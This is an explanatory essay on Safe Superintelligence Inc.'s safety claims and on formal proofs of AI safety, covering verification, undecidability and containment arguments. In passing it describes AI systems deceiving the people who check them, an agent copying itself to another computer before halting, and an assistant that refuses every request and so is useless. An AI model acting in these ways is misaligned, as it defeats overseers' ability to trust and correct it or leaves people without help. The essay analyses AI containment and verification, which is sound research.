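# Safe Superintelligence Inc. and the idea of provably safe superintelligence

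## What has Safe Superintelligence Inc. promised?

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial-intelligence company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left his post as chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. SSI's one declared aim is to build a safe superintelligence. The stronger phrase "provably safe" comes from a separate research tradition, and this section checks whether SSI has ever used it or meant it.

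A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. OpenAI has described future systems that would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It compared the technology to nuclear energy because, with both, reacting only after an accident may be too late.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network takes in numbers that represent, say, a sentence. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negatives with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. The weights start out random. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the desired output on an enormous number of examples, each time adjusting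 the weights slightly to reduce the error. No programmer writes the resulting rules, and nobody can tell what a large network will do by looking over its weights.

The remaining ways to find out whether such a system is safe are to test it or to prove something about it. For example, imagine a toy network that takes a single input x, anywhere from 0 to 1, and outputs 2x − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. It counts as safe if the output never goes above 1. Testing x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 gives outputs of 0, 0 and 0.8, but this checks only three of infinitely many inputs. A proof can cover all of them, because if x is at most 1, then 2x − 1 is also at most 1, and so is zero. The proof assumes that the formula describes the real system and that x stays in its range. If x were 3, the output would be 5, which is above the safe limit.

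The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that wants guarantees of this kind for advanced AI, also says that testing is crucial for finding failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent".

### The founding statement

SSI has said little in public. On its website, the company calls itself a "straight-shot" lab, meaning that it intends to build superintelligence without selling lesser products first. The founders write that they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems that require engineering and scientific breakthroughs. They plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead". They say this will let the company "scale in peace", and that its business model will shield the work from short-term commercial pressure.

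Checking SSI's promise that safety "always remains ahead" of capability would require measuring both on a common scale, and SSI has published none. A more charitable reading is that SSI will not build its next, more powerful system until it knows how to keep that system safe. A company could follow that rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether SSI does as long as it publishes neither its capability results nor its safety results.

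Sutskever told Bloomberg in June 2024 that SSI means safe "like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". GZERO's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes the remark and explains that "trust and safety" is what internet companies call content moderation. Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence* (2024) reproduces more of the interview, in which Sutskever said that, at the most basic level, the system should not harm humanity on a large scale. Beyond that, he would like it to be a force for good, operating on values such as liberty and democracy. He had in mind a giant data center that develops technology on its own, which would be much bigger than a chatbot. According to AIwire (2024), he also wanted safety engineered into the system itself rather than added afterwards as guardrails.

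Sutskever's nuclear comparison makes clear that he means catastrophic harms, but it doesn't include a way to show that they won't happen. When reporters asked him about this in Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (September 2024), he offered no method. He said that many people were thinking about "the steps and the tests" for more powerful AI, that a lot of research remained, and that he did not want to claim definitive answers yet. He called it "one of the things we'll figure out".

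### What Sutskever added in 2025

Sutskever gave the fullest account of SSI's thinking in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He starts from the view that AI models generalize dramatically worse than people, meaning that they do much worse on cases that differ from their training examples. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He said the models of late 2025 were like the first student, only more so. He thought this might help explain why a model could score very well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

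Sutskever suggested that alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend, may be largely a problem of unreliable generalization. A system's ability to learn human values is fragile, and so is its ability to act on them, and he asked whether both are instances of unreliable generalization. He left that question open, and said that what would happen if generalization were much better is "still unanswerable".

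If Sutskever is right, working on safety and capabilities "in tandem" makes sense, because one line of research would improve both. But a system that generalizes well applies whatever it has learned to new situations, so if it has learned a slightly wrong aim, it will pursue that aim effectively in situations nobody foresaw. Sutskever himself says that people generalize well, and some people are dangerous. Reliable generalization therefore seems necessary for alignment, but it doesn't settle which aim the system should have.

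Sutskever did propose an aim, which is to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thinks this may be easier than building an AI that cares about human life alone, because the AI will itself be sentient, and because we understand others with the same mental circuits we use to understand ourselves, which produces empathy as a by-product. He made a large assumption in taking the AI's sentience as given.

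Patel objected that there would eventually be trillions of AIs, making up most sentient beings, so an AI that cared for all sentient life might not leave much of a place for humans. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life was possibly not the best criterion, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when the time comes. He added that a sufficiently powerful system pursuing that goal very single-mindedly might produce results people would not like, and that it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he was not sure how. The earlier essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) proposes a different aim, arguing that alignment is "not about loving humanity" but about "robust reasonable compliance".

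In the interview, Sutskever also described a system that would keep learning after release. He compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and quick but without much knowledge, who is sent to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, with a period of trial and error on the job. This matters for any guarantee because a certificate covering the weights on the day of release would not by itself cover the weights a month later.

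In 2024 Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then. Patel also asked whether this "straight shot" was still the plan, and Sutskever answered "Maybe." He said that timelines might turn out to be long and that there is a lot of value in having the best AI out in the world where people can see it. Patel argued that airplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and that it was hard to think of an engineering field that had become safer mainly through thinking ahead. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He also said that over the previous year he had come to see releasing AI incrementally and in advance as more important, and that this might affect SSI's plans.

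That is a real change from the founding statement, when the company planned to insulate itself from the market until it had built superintelligence. By the end of 2025, its founder thought that contact with the world was part of making superintelligence safe.

### Nvidia and the rumours of a first model

On July 27, 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a long-term partnership with SSI and an investment in the company (NVIDIA, 2026). The joint announcement describes SSI as pursuing a new research direction toward "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", but does not define "robustly" or "aligned". In ordinary technical use, a property is robust if it survives a change of conditions. That fits the goal Sutskever had described to Patel, but it is considerably weaker than a mathematical proof of safety.

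Nvidia said that it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. This is some evidence in the research's favor, since Nvidia has good engineers and SSI had shown its work to very few people. But Nvidia supplies SSI with chips and now owns part of it, and it could be right that SSI's method deserves more computing power without knowing whether the method is safe. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that, according to Nvidia, SSI had achieved significant research milestones, but the announcement itself contains no such statement.

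SSI has nothing to sell, yet SiliconANGLE put its funding at more than $7 billion and its valuation at $32 billion. SiliconANGLE also noted that SSI had not yet released any notable models or research papers. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects to have ten times its present computing power within 12 months. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever now runs the company with Levy.

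In August 2026, rumours spread that SSI was about to release its first model. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, traced them to a handful of people. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned a release that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just gained access to what would be the year's most important model release, but he did not name the model or its maker. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, passed on what he called unverified talk of a breakthrough in continual learning at a lab outside the leading group.

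Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) added a guess that the rumoured model would update its weights while it reads. In existing models, the weights stay fixed after training, and a document that a user supplies stays in a temporary window of text only until the conversation ends. Some experts in the report thought that updating the weights would also make the model safer, and others doubted that SSI had built a safer model at all.

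All of this was hearsay, and much of it came from investors in the company. SSI does not seem to have released anything by early December 2026. If it had released a product in August, that first product would have been well short of superintelligence, and SSI said in 2024 that it would not make such a product.

### Reactions, and what can be said for SSI

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, joked about the launch that SSI was bound to succeed, because a superintelligence that nobody ever achieves "is guaranteed to be safe". Analytics India Magazine quotes him in *OpenAI is Not Open, will Safe Superintelligence be Safe?*

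GZERO complained that Sutskever's idea of safety was too narrow, and asked whether a system would still count as safe if it perpetuated racial bias, made things up or deceived its users. SSI can answer the concerns about bias and invented facts by saying that it openly chose to work on the largest harms. Deception is harder to dismiss, because a system that deceives the people checking it could also hide those larger harms.

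Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence*, published on the day of the launch, raises a different worry. Without a product, the company would have no revenue, and common estimates at the time put the cost of the necessary computers at $100 billion or more. On this view, Sutskever most likely believed he could build superintelligence for far less by finding much better algorithms. If he was right, superintelligence would arrive much sooner than almost anyone thought. A safety company would then have shortened the time everyone else had to prepare, and it would have to keep safety ahead, as promised, while progress was much faster.

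SSI is also secretive about its research. When Patel asked Sutskever how machines might learn as people do, he said that he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one of them. Outsiders have to take it on trust that the ideas exist and are good. In 2024 Sutskever had told Reuters that no AI company was open-sourcing its main work any more, and that he hoped SSI could release some, if not all, of its safety research. More than two years after its founding, SSI had published no research, according to 机器之心. Secrecy about how to build a more capable system is easy to defend on safety grounds, since publishing would help every competitor, but it is much harder to defend for a method of checking whether a system is safe, which other companies could use too.

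There is still a decent case in SSI's favour. Sutskever's interest in safety predates the company. He co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked to keep AI in line with human values and which OpenAI disbanded after he and his co-lead, Jan Leike, left (Fortune, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who trained Sutskever, said of the disputes at OpenAI that people like Sutskever "wanted significant resources to be spent on safety" (Fortune, 2024). Hinton's remark is evidence of motive, not of results. Sutskever has also been modest about SSI. He told Patel that he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were right, and he called this "an attempt".

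### Has SSI claimed a proof?

As far as the public record shows, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has not promised that its superintelligence will be provably safe. Its founding statement does not mention proof, verification or guarantees. In his remarks to Bloomberg and Reuters, Sutskever spoke of values, engineering, steps and tests. In his long interview with Patel, he used "prove" only of research ideas, as when he said that SSI had enough computing power to prove, to itself and to others, that its approach was correct, by which he meant a convincing experiment. The strongest phrase in the Nvidia announcement is "robustly aligned".

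It is unclear who first applied the phrase "provably safe" to the company, and there is no sign that SSI did. The confusion is understandable, because the company's name makes safety sound like an established property of its product, and a comparison with nuclear safety suggests strict standards and certification.

RESI, by contrast, has set out to get guarantees. Its founders include researchers from cryptography, a field that progressed by turning vague notions of secrecy into exact definitions and then inventing mechanisms to satisfy them. They want to specify safety properties in advance, state the assumptions, analyse the guarantees before deployment, and identify what cannot be achieved. RESI and SSI agree that safety belongs in the design from the start, but a proof needs an exact description of the system and a written requirement for it to meet. SSI has published neither, and Sutskever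 told Patel in 2025 that "we don't know how to build" the kind of system he was talking about.

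## What could "provably safe" mean?

A safety proof has four parts: the object it is about, the property it establishes, the assumptions it rests on and the strength of its conclusion. Two companies could both call their systems provably safe but differ on all four. In the toy example from the previous section, the object was a formula, the property was that the output never goes above 1, the assumption was that x stays between 0 and 1, and the conclusion always held.

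Engineers who verify chips and software use nearly the same list. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes in a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the claim being checked as E, M ⊨ P, or "in environment E, system M satisfies property P".

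For a learned system, Wing suggests replacing E with D, a description of the data, including data the system has not yet processed. The proof need not cover all possible data, because a learned system is only supposed to work on the kinds of data the world produces. Someone has to specify those kinds, and Wing asks why anyone should trust that description, since it may rest on the same assumptions used to build the system. The property to be proved also depends on the task. For example, a program that detects cars on the road should ignore a dented door, but a program that inspects cars in a factory should flag it.

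The strongest proof would show that a system is always safe. For learned systems, the conclusion is more often that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is some small number. The risk accumulates over repeated steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a system proved safe inside a world model, a mathematical description of its surroundings. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 50,000, a number of replies that a popular assistant would produce within minutes.

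*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of such a theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A system with a valid proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its bin onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. A proof that it meets its requirement would be correct. No one can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

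### Where the phrase comes from

Cryptographers were using "provably secure" decades before anyone applied such words to AI. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number, which everybody believed to be very hard. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, uses the case as a warning. Nobody had proved that factoring is hard, and Rabin's theorem, though true, didn't cover an attack that another cryptographer, Ron Rivest, soon pointed out. An attacker who tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message could break the system much more easily.

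Engineers similarly came to call software "provably safe" when someone had checked it against written safety criteria. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it matches its specification.

MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably friendly" for AI because people kept taking it to mean a 100% guarantee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, had explained in 2005 that he wanted proof for its reliability over many steps, rather than for certainty. If the underlying axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. This matters for an AI that keeps rewriting itself, because if each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, at least one of ten thousand rewrites almost certainly will.

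Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, called for "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values" in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), an essay for the website Edge. When Quanta Magazine asked him what that meant in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called it "a deliberately provocative statement", since "provably" and "human values" seem incompatible. He hoped to show that a machine that had got the basics of human values right "cannot be very harmful". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were more careful in their research priorities, where they separated the problem of proving that a system meets its requirements from the problem of choosing good requirements. By 2017 Russell was using the phrase "provably beneficial".

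In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) returned to a usage closer to the engineers'. They call a system provably safe if it can be proved to meet formal specifications written by humans. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) set out a research area on world models and proofs for the British funding agency ARIA, which folded it into another area in August 2026. Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia and Wing co-wrote the 2024 paper on "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier.

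A system can be safe without being beneficial. In formal verification, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. An assistant that refuses every request can satisfy such a property, even though it would be of little use to anyone.

### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a company promises that "this assistant will never help cause a mass-casualty event". That is close to the minimum Sutskever described to Bloomberg, a system that does not harm humanity on a large scale. To prove the promise, the company would first have to state it mathematically, which it could try in at least five ways.

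**A claim about the network's inputs and outputs.** Write f for the function that the network computes and X for a set of inputs:

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies P

In words, every input in the set gets an acceptable output. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for proving statements like this. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, 2019) describes the task geometrically, as sending the whole input set through the network and checking whether the result overlaps with a set of dangerous outputs. The toy network sends the inputs from 0 to 1 onto the outputs from 0 to 1, so none of these inputs produces a dangerous output, which would be above 1.

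For the assistant, X might be every message up to some length, and P might be that the reply contains nothing from a list of forbidden texts, such as the smallpox genome. This property is precise but far too weak, because no list contains every rewording. Worse, an explanation of how to keep cell cultures alive might help a thousand students and one terrorist. If they all type the same question, x and f(x) are the same for all of them, and what separates the terrorist from the students lies outside the network.

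**A claim about an AI acting in a world model.** This brings the outside world in. Let π be the assistant's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions given what it has observed so far, and let M be a set of world models:

for all m in M, Pr(harm | π, m) ≤ ε

So in every world that M allows, the chance of harm is at most ε. Using a set of models lets the designers be less specific where they know little. Russell illustrated this to Quanta Magazine with air traffic control. Engineers can't predict exactly how each airplane will move, but they can specify limits on how it accelerates and prove that no two real airplanes will collide as long as they all stay within those limits. Seshia and colleagues add that designers should choose assumptions the system can monitor while it runs, so that it can detect when the proof no longer applies.

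People have no equivalent of an acceleration limit, though, and M would have to cover what they do with the assistant's advice. The company would also need a definition of "help cause". Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition for harm, in which an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. But suppose a poisoner gets a recipe from the assistant that he would otherwise have found in a library an hour later. The same people would have died if the assistant had refused, so by this test the assistant caused no harm, though most people would say that it helped. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and say that the full account of causation is more complicated.

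**A claim about each output, checked before use.** Here y is one proposed action and c is a proof that comes with it:

if check(y, c) = yes, then y satisfies P

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, George Necula's idea from the 1990s of shipping a program with a proof that the receiving computer can check before running it. In their version, a machine carries out an AI's action only if the check succeeds. This is appealing because the theorem is about the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long, so the AI that produced the action can be inscrutable or even hostile.

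They apply this to a case in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their plan, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. The company's sentence then narrows to something like "this synthesizer will never make these sequences". That guarantee would be well worth having, but it wouldn't cover a synthesizer without the check or a dangerous sequence that nobody has put on the list. It also wouldn't cover plain advice, because a person can act on a chat reply without using a machine that checks for a proof.

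**A theorem about an idealised agent or a training method.** One version is:

if A solves problem F, then E[U | A] ≥ E[U | no A]

*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) sets out a "desired theorem". The aim is to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that the human does at least as well with the robot as without it, on average over what might happen. The problem Russell has in mind is an assistance game, in which the robot has to learn what the human wants from the human's behaviour.

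Theorems in statistical learning theory guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a training method produces a system with an error rate of at most ε. Russell and colleagues warn that most of these theorems assume unrealistically simple settings, such as training examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and that even then they require prohibitively many examples.

The company could now say that an assistant that solved F perfectly would leave people better off on average. Somebody would still have to show that this particular trained network solves F. "On average" is also a serious weakness, since a machine that cured most cancers and helped start one plague might meet that standard. It is also unclear whose wishes count when the terrorist is one of the humans the machine learns from.

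**A reasoned estimate.** When no proof is available, the company can still give a number:

p̂(harm) ≤ ε

The hat marks p as an estimate, which new considerations may raise or lower. A heuristic argument is a structured way to make such an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues accept some estimates as guarantees, provided the estimates are certain to converge on the right answer as computing power grows. They rank verification methods from level 0 to level 10. A level 6 method would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, the tester also knows how much remains uncovered when testing stops, and at level 9, the probability of failure has a proven upper limit. They think strong guarantees start at level 8.

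Simple testing falls well short of this. Dalrymple and colleagues say that after a million miles without an intervention, a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for that is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles, and even then other drivers might start to behave differently around the car. Nobody can estimate the rate of mass-casualty events by counting them in tests like this.

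The estimate might be that the assistant has a less than one-in-a-million chance of helping to cause such an event next year. Of the five versions, only this one can leave "help cause" in ordinary English and only this one proves nothing, since the estimate leaves out anything the estimators didn't think of.

### Can the promise be written down?

Some safety requirements are formally specifiable, meaning they can be stated mathematically with little loss of meaning. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. They can't formally define what counts as recognizing a pedestrian, but they don't need to, because the requirement applies to the car as a whole rather than to its learned perception system. Tegmark and Omohundro give another example, the requirement that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials.

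Other requirements can so far be specified only informally. People understand them, argue about them and apply them case by case, but nobody knows how to turn them into something a computer can check. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. With enough work, some of these requirements may become formal.

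There may also be parts of safety that nobody can specify, even in prose. Wing says that properties such as transparency and ethics "may not be formalizable", and Russell allowed in 2015 that human values might always stay somewhat mysterious. Verification can't cover these parts. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much of safety they make up, and the answer greatly affects whether provable safety is worth pursuing.

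Some parts of the company's sentence are easier to define formally than others. "Mass-casualty event" could mean, say, a thousand deaths within a month, but "help cause" is informal at best. Even chip designers, whose properties are much easier to write, never quite know when they are done verifying. According to *Sciduction* (2012), that often depends on whether they have written enough properties, and the right ones.

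## Do undecidability theorems rule out a proof of safety?

Suppose the company in the previous section has somehow defined "help cause" exactly. Undecidability theorems alone don't rule out a proof of its promise, because the company only needs a proof about one program, which it gets to design. The well-known argument that it couldn't prove its promise relies on the correct mathematical result that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will do harm.

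### A perfect harm detector

The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This can be very hard even for a short program. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem will never stop, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that no counterexample exists.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. Then anyone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no procedure can solve every case of it.

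In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as never printing the letter X, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can tell for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about the code itself, such as whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

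The best-known application to AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a superintelligent machine that takes in the state of the world, and a guard that lets the machine's program run only if it will not harm humans. The guard needs a harm detector. To show that a perfect one is impossible, they describe a program with two steps:

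1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm humans.

T has no connection to the outside world, so the first step does no harm. The second step happens only if T stops. A perfect detector would therefore output "harmful" exactly when T stops on I. Since this holds for any T and I, the detector would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible to solve.

The same construction works for chatbots. The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a language model that can advocate violence if and only if T stops, so no procedure can determine for every language model whether it might ever advocate violence.

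### A program built to be checked

Rice's theorem is about procedures that have to work for all programs. CSER, a University of Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that engineers want to check particular programs. Similarly, people can prove particular mathematical statements, such as Pythagoras's theorem, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

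*design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a function that is supposed to add *a* and *b*. The function first runs a program *T* for *a* steps, and if *T* has stopped by then, it returns a sum that is one too small. The function is a correct adder only if *T* never stops, which may be impossible to find out. But someone building a calculator can leave *T* out.

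A checker can also reject any program it cannot prove safe. Turing's argument requires H to give a definite answer for every program. If H is allowed to answer "don't know", it can give that answer for D without being wrong. Such a checker will reject some programs that are in fact safe, which is tolerable if their developers can rewrite them until they pass.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. In 2021 they wrote that a practical guard would have to allow "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), does not include that concession, and its abstract calls containment impossible, whereas the 2021 abstract calls "total containment" impossible. But even the concession is too pessimistic, because a guard that can refuse programs need not let any harmful ones through.

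Their better argument is that the restrictions would make the AI useless. They accept that formal verification works for limited programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, a superintelligence needs a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input.

They may be right, but this is a guess about engineering that no theorem supports. The ability to run any program doesn't by itself prevent a proof. The operating-system core seL4, for example, has been verified even though it runs whatever programs its users load. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that powerful AI will be unpredictable, but people can prove things about systems they cannot predict. It is easy to prove that a strong chess program only makes legal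 moves, even though nobody knows which move it will make next.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use "busy beavers" to show how hard such questions are in practice. A busy beaver is a very simple idealised computer that writes the most symbols before stopping of any with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2021 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run forever, and Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse than these. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a proof checked in the proof assistant Coq. People can therefore solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but even with only five states, this one took 35 years from the discovery of the record-holding machine.

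### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a single pass through the network always ends. If the input is L bits long, a computer could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs. The safety of such a network is therefore decidable, although trying every input would take far too long for any network of practical interest.

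Even if a program always halts, its behavior may be impossible to verify unless the length of its input is limited. The strange adder above halts on every input, but it can still be impossible to establish whether it adds correctly, because there are infinitely many numbers to add. Melo and colleagues assume a limit on input length in their example of a network, but they leave it out when they conclude that developers can check the alignment of any AI model that always halts.

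A chatbot writes a reply in many passes. Each pass adds a piece of a word to the text, and the next pass runs on the longer text, until one produces a marker that ends the reply. Nobody can guarantee that the marker will come, so developers cut the reply off at a maximum length. An agent puts this process inside another loop, in which the model uses tools, reads the results, stores notes, and writes and runs code, possibly for days.

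The two-step program of Alfonseca and colleagues looks much less contrived when applied to agents. A user might tell an agent to run a script and delete the backups when it finishes. Whether the backups survive then depends on whether the script stops. A developer can still prove that the agent never deletes backups by denying it permission to do so, but then the agent can't delete them even when someone has a good reason. The proof also has to cover each new tool the agent can use and each new place it can store notes.

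Strictly speaking, real computers escape Rice's theorem because their memory is finite. This is little comfort, since a single megabit of memory already has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to make agents halt within a manageable time. A simple counter could stop the agent after a fixed number of steps, or a hidden parameter could push it into one of a few final states that it cannot leave. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. They also propose scoring the agent by

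U = R − C(t)

where R is the reward for what it has achieved and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. They compare the result to mortality in living things.

The counter would work, and a proof that it works would be short. The scoring rule is much weaker, because a trained network may not pursue the score its designers wrote down, which is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to solve. Halting also doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that halts after an hour could first start a copy of itself on another computer, or spend its first minute explaining how to make a virus. Melo and colleagues agree that halting only makes the question of alignment answerable.

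To get the right answer, they would add a "judge" function that checks each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default instead. This guarantees whatever the judge tests for, provided the judge always halts. They think safety has to come from the architecture in this way, which they say supports Tegmark and Omohundro's case for building systems out of components with proven properties. They admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

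### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a result that sounds more damaging. An AI system, they show, cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. They define the three terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe, on whatever evidence.
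- A system is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Let A be a system for judging whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, Gödel_program, that runs A on Gödel_program's own code. If A outputs "always stops", the program loops forever. If A outputs anything else, the program stops at once.

A safe system can't answer "always stops", because giving that answer would make it false. So Gödel_program does stop, at least in the simple case where A always gives some answer. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to prove that the program stops. A can never give that answer, so people can solve a problem that A cannot, which means that A is not an AGI.

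Teaching A the answer doesn't help, because the improved system has its own Gödel_program. Panigrahy and Sharan also tried a looser definition of safety, in which the system states probabilities that only have to be right to within 25 percentage points. Even then, if the system itself always stops, it always abstains on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%. Time limits don't remove the problem either. For any limit, some program has a short proof that it won't stop in time, but a safe, trusted system would have to run for nearly that long before it could say so.

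The advantage that humans have here is like a bystander's. If an honest woman is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?", she can't truthfully say yes or no. A bystander can correctly say that she won't answer no, but that doesn't make the bystander cleverer. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior in general, and that their system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also stress that their definitions are strict and that real deployments might rely on more practical ones.

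The theorem is not much of an obstacle for a company that wants to prove its assistant safe. "Safe" here means making no false claims, so a system that answers "don't know" about Gödel_program is safe, and its answer hurts no one. The company would only have to give up the claim that its assistant can solve every problem a human can. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that self-referential problems may come up in practice once systems are general enough, but they give no example in which failing to solve one would be dangerous.

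### Can an AI vouch for its successor?

Safety is harder to prove for a system that rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but replies to Melo and colleagues that the check won't carry over to the system's next version. The paper describes self-modification as a rule that turns each version into the next, and applies Rice's theorem to that rule to show that no procedure can tell, for every system, whether its safety will be the same after the next step. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

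That conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and a developer can choose a rule that never does. For example, the rule could install a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that it is safe, and otherwise keep the old version. If the first version is safe and the checker is reliable, every later version is safe, however much its behaviour changes.

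The difficulty begins when each version of the AI has to judge the next one by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this case in 2013. Their agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. Suppose it could build a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, S. The agent can't approve the successor's actions one by one, because it can't foresee what a smarter agent will do. It needs the general principle that any action S proves safe really is safe.

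Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, puts this principle out of reach. For any statement P and any proof system S that can handle ordinary arithmetic:

if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P

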